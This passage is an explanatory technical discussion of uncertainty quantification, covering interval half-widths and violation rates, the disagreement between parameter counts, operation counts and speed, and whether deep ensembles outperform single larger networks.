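Papers usually report the ordinary average of the half-widths, which is smaller than the root mean square unless all the half-widths are equal:

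(root-mean-square half-width)² = (average half-width)² + variance of the half-widths

The approximate Gaussian process had no violations, but its typical error of 0.30 was larger than its average half-width of 0.23. This is possible only if the half-widths varied a lot, with a standard deviation of at least √(0.092 − 0.053) ≈ 0.20. That much variation is surprising within one run, because the training points were spread evenly over the whole range.

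A likelier explanation is that a few runs failed. If the model predicted zero everywhere in two of the ten runs, the average squared error in those runs would be about 0.5, and a constant half-width would have to be about 1 to avoid violations. Even if the other eight runs had negligible errors and widths, the averages over all ten would be about 0.10 for the squared error and 0.20 for the half-width. The reported values are 0.092 and 0.23. If so, in most runs the model was much more accurate and its bounds were much narrower than the averages in the table suggest.

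The exact Gaussian process had violations, so its typical error may exceed its half-width. The same reasoning gives the size of those violations. If the half-width was 0.02 everywhere, the 63.6% of test points inside the bounds contribute at most 0.636 × 0.02² ≈ 0.00025 to the average squared error of 0.002. The other 36.4% must contribute the rest, so their typical error is about √(0.00175 / 0.364) ≈ 0.07, which is 3.5 half-widths or about ten of the model's predicted standard deviations.

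Many of the misses were therefore large, and making the intervals 3.3 times wider would not be enough, although it would be if the errors were Gaussian. Ataei and colleagues attribute the violations to a variance that collapses as the data become denser. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Gaussian process with a suitable length-scale and 1,000 noise-free points should predict a cosine almost perfectly. Poorly fitted hyperparameters in some runs could explain both the errors and the violations.

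The average half-widths for SNGP and the ensemble were 3.0 and 2.8 times their typical errors, close to the 3 expected of a 3-sigma interval. Yet the function fell outside their bounds at 3.7% and 2.8% of test points, rather than the expected 0.27%. Their bounds had about the right width on average but were too narrow in some places or some runs.

### Parameters, operations and time

Measures of efficiency often disagree in other areas of machine learning too. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared parameter counts, the number of arithmetic operations and speed. Their clearest example is the vision transformer, an image-recognition network that divides each picture into square patches. The table shows four versions that differ only in patch size.

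| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.5 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The version with the most parameters is 65 times faster than the one with the fewest. The network applies the same weights to every patch, so splitting the input into smaller patches takes more computation. Larger patches need a slightly bigger input layer, which adds parameters.

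Monte Carlo dropout also reuses its weights, so its parameter count understates how much computation it needs. A dropout network that makes 100 random passes per prediction has a fifth as many parameters as an ensemble of five such networks, but it needs 20 times as many operations. A developer whose controller must react within milliseconds would probably prefer the ensemble.

Operation counts have limits too, because they ignore memory access and how much of the work a computer can do in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared a network with many layers to one with wide layers, with similar numbers of parameters and operations in both. The deep network looked better by both counts but had no such advantage in speed, because its layers must run one after another. Speed also depends on the hardware and the quality of the software, as K-DAREK's knot search illustrates.

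Matching models on one of these measures can therefore put a competitor at a disadvantage on another. Dehghani and colleagues mention a comparison at equal computation in which the researchers shrank the baseline to 20 million parameters, while the new model had 425 million. Dehghani's group considers parameter count the most problematic measure when architectures differ, and recommends reporting all available measures. Within one family of models, however, the measures usually rise and fall together. For example, doubling the number of ensemble members doubles the parameters, operations and training time.

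### Do more parameters improve calibration?

Adding members to an ensemble improves calibration in one respect, because it gives a better estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose that f(x) comes from the same Gaussian distribution as the members' predictions. A 3-sigma interval then misses it at these rates:

| Members | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 0.5% |
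| Unlimited | 0.27% |

In practice, the assumption is often false, and adding members cannot correct errors that all members share or account for noise that they leave out. The ensemble of 40 networks that Kompa and colleagues tested on the Power Plant data still missed 60% of the observations. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, ensembles of five are common and larger ones bring diminishing returns. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In regression, ensembles of five typically assigned only about 5% more likelihood to the test data than a single network did, and ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

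An additional member can even improve coverage because it predicts badly. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight molecular data sets. Coverage came near the 90% target only on the acidity data, where it was 84.3%. On these data, four of the networks had typical errors between 0.49 and 0.66, but the average over all five was 0.69, so the fifth must have had an error above 0.8. The paper suggests that this network may have raised coverage by increasing the spread of the predictions. None of the networks predicted the noise, which probably contributed to the low coverage on the other data sets.

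Making a network larger has no consistent effect on model uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in image classifiers. Across four sizes of one kind of network, from 12 to 60 million parameters, uncertainty rose with size when the networks were trained with a form of variational inference, but not with dropout. In vision transformers, it fell as the networks grew. Rosso and colleagues suspect that larger transformers learn smoother representations, so different dropout passes give more similar predictions. These trends do not show whether calibration improved, because a fall in uncertainty is justified only if errors fall too.

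Pearce and colleagues measured how far the predictions of their anchored ensemble, including the uncertainty, differed from those of a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. On the Boston house prices, the difference shrank as they added networks and made them wider, but some remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units. If these networks had one hidden layer and 13 inputs, the ensemble had about 600,000 parameters, which take 2.5 MB. The exact Gaussian process that it approximates needs less memory on a data set this small, since the matrix for all 506 houses takes about 1 MB.

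The largest study of this kind concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable part of a model's average prediction loss into two components. The *visible* part is the improvement from combining the ensemble members' predictions, which reflects their disagreement. The *invisible* part is the avoidable loss that remains after combining them, including errors that all the members share because the models are too small to represent the true pattern. This division resembles the earlier identity for the squared errors of ensemble members.

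Both parts of the avoidable loss shrink as models grow, but the visible part, disagreement, shrinks more slowly. For one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the visible part is proportional to (size)^−0.162 and the invisible part to (size)^−0.240. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. If disagreement accounted for 10% of the avoidable loss before this increase, it would account for about 12% after it. An ensemble's disagreement thus becomes a slightly better guide to its errors as the models grow, but most of the error can remain invisible.

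### An ensemble or one larger network

A developer with room for a million parameters could train five networks of 200,000 each or one network of a million. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to changes in the data. They also found that ensemble members disagree most where a larger network would improve the prediction most.

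Comparisons between ensembles and single networks do not always use models of equal size. Dern and colleagues, for example, mention an ensemble of four networks and a single network four times as wide as each member. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, and at four times the width it has 160,000. The wide network therefore has roughly 16 times as many parameters as one member, or four times as many as the whole ensemble.

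Dern and colleagues compared regression models at equal size. Their theory uses the random-feature networks described earlier. An ensemble of M networks with D features each has the same expected prediction as a single network with M · D features, so their accuracy differs only through the random variation in their predictions. With Gaussian features and N training points, this variance is proportional to

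- 1 / (M · (D − N − 1)) for the ensemble
- 1 / (M · D − N − 1) for the single network

With four networks of 200 features each and 12 training points, the denominators are 748 for the ensemble and 787 for the single network, so the ensemble's variance is 5% larger. With 100 training points, they are 396 and 699, and the ensemble's variance is 77% larger. The single network's advantage is greater when the number of features in each ensemble member is closer to the number of training points. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 cases of California house prices. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had almost the same error.

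*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves a stronger result for optimally regularised random-feature models. For a fixed total number of features, a single model always has the lowest expected error. An ensemble can do better only if it has more features in total, and even then it often does not. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that, in language models, ensembles become more competitive with a single model of the same total parameter count as that count grows.

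Most of these results concern prediction accuracy rather than bounds. An ensemble gives a function interval without further work, while a larger single network needs an added method to produce any bound. Two models with the same accuracy and parameter count can therefore have very different violation rates, so a fair comparison would have to count violations for both.

Developers have also tried to get an ensemble's uncertainty estimates with fewer parameters. In a BatchEnsemble, all the members share one weight matrix, and each member rescales its entries using its own two short vectors. For a layer that connects 256 units to 256 others, five independent networks need 327,680 weights, while a BatchEnsemble with five members needs 68,096, about 4% more than a single network. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that a BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration closely matched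 those of a single network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains that the shared weights dominate training, so the members are almost identical and their predictions differ less than those of independent networks would.
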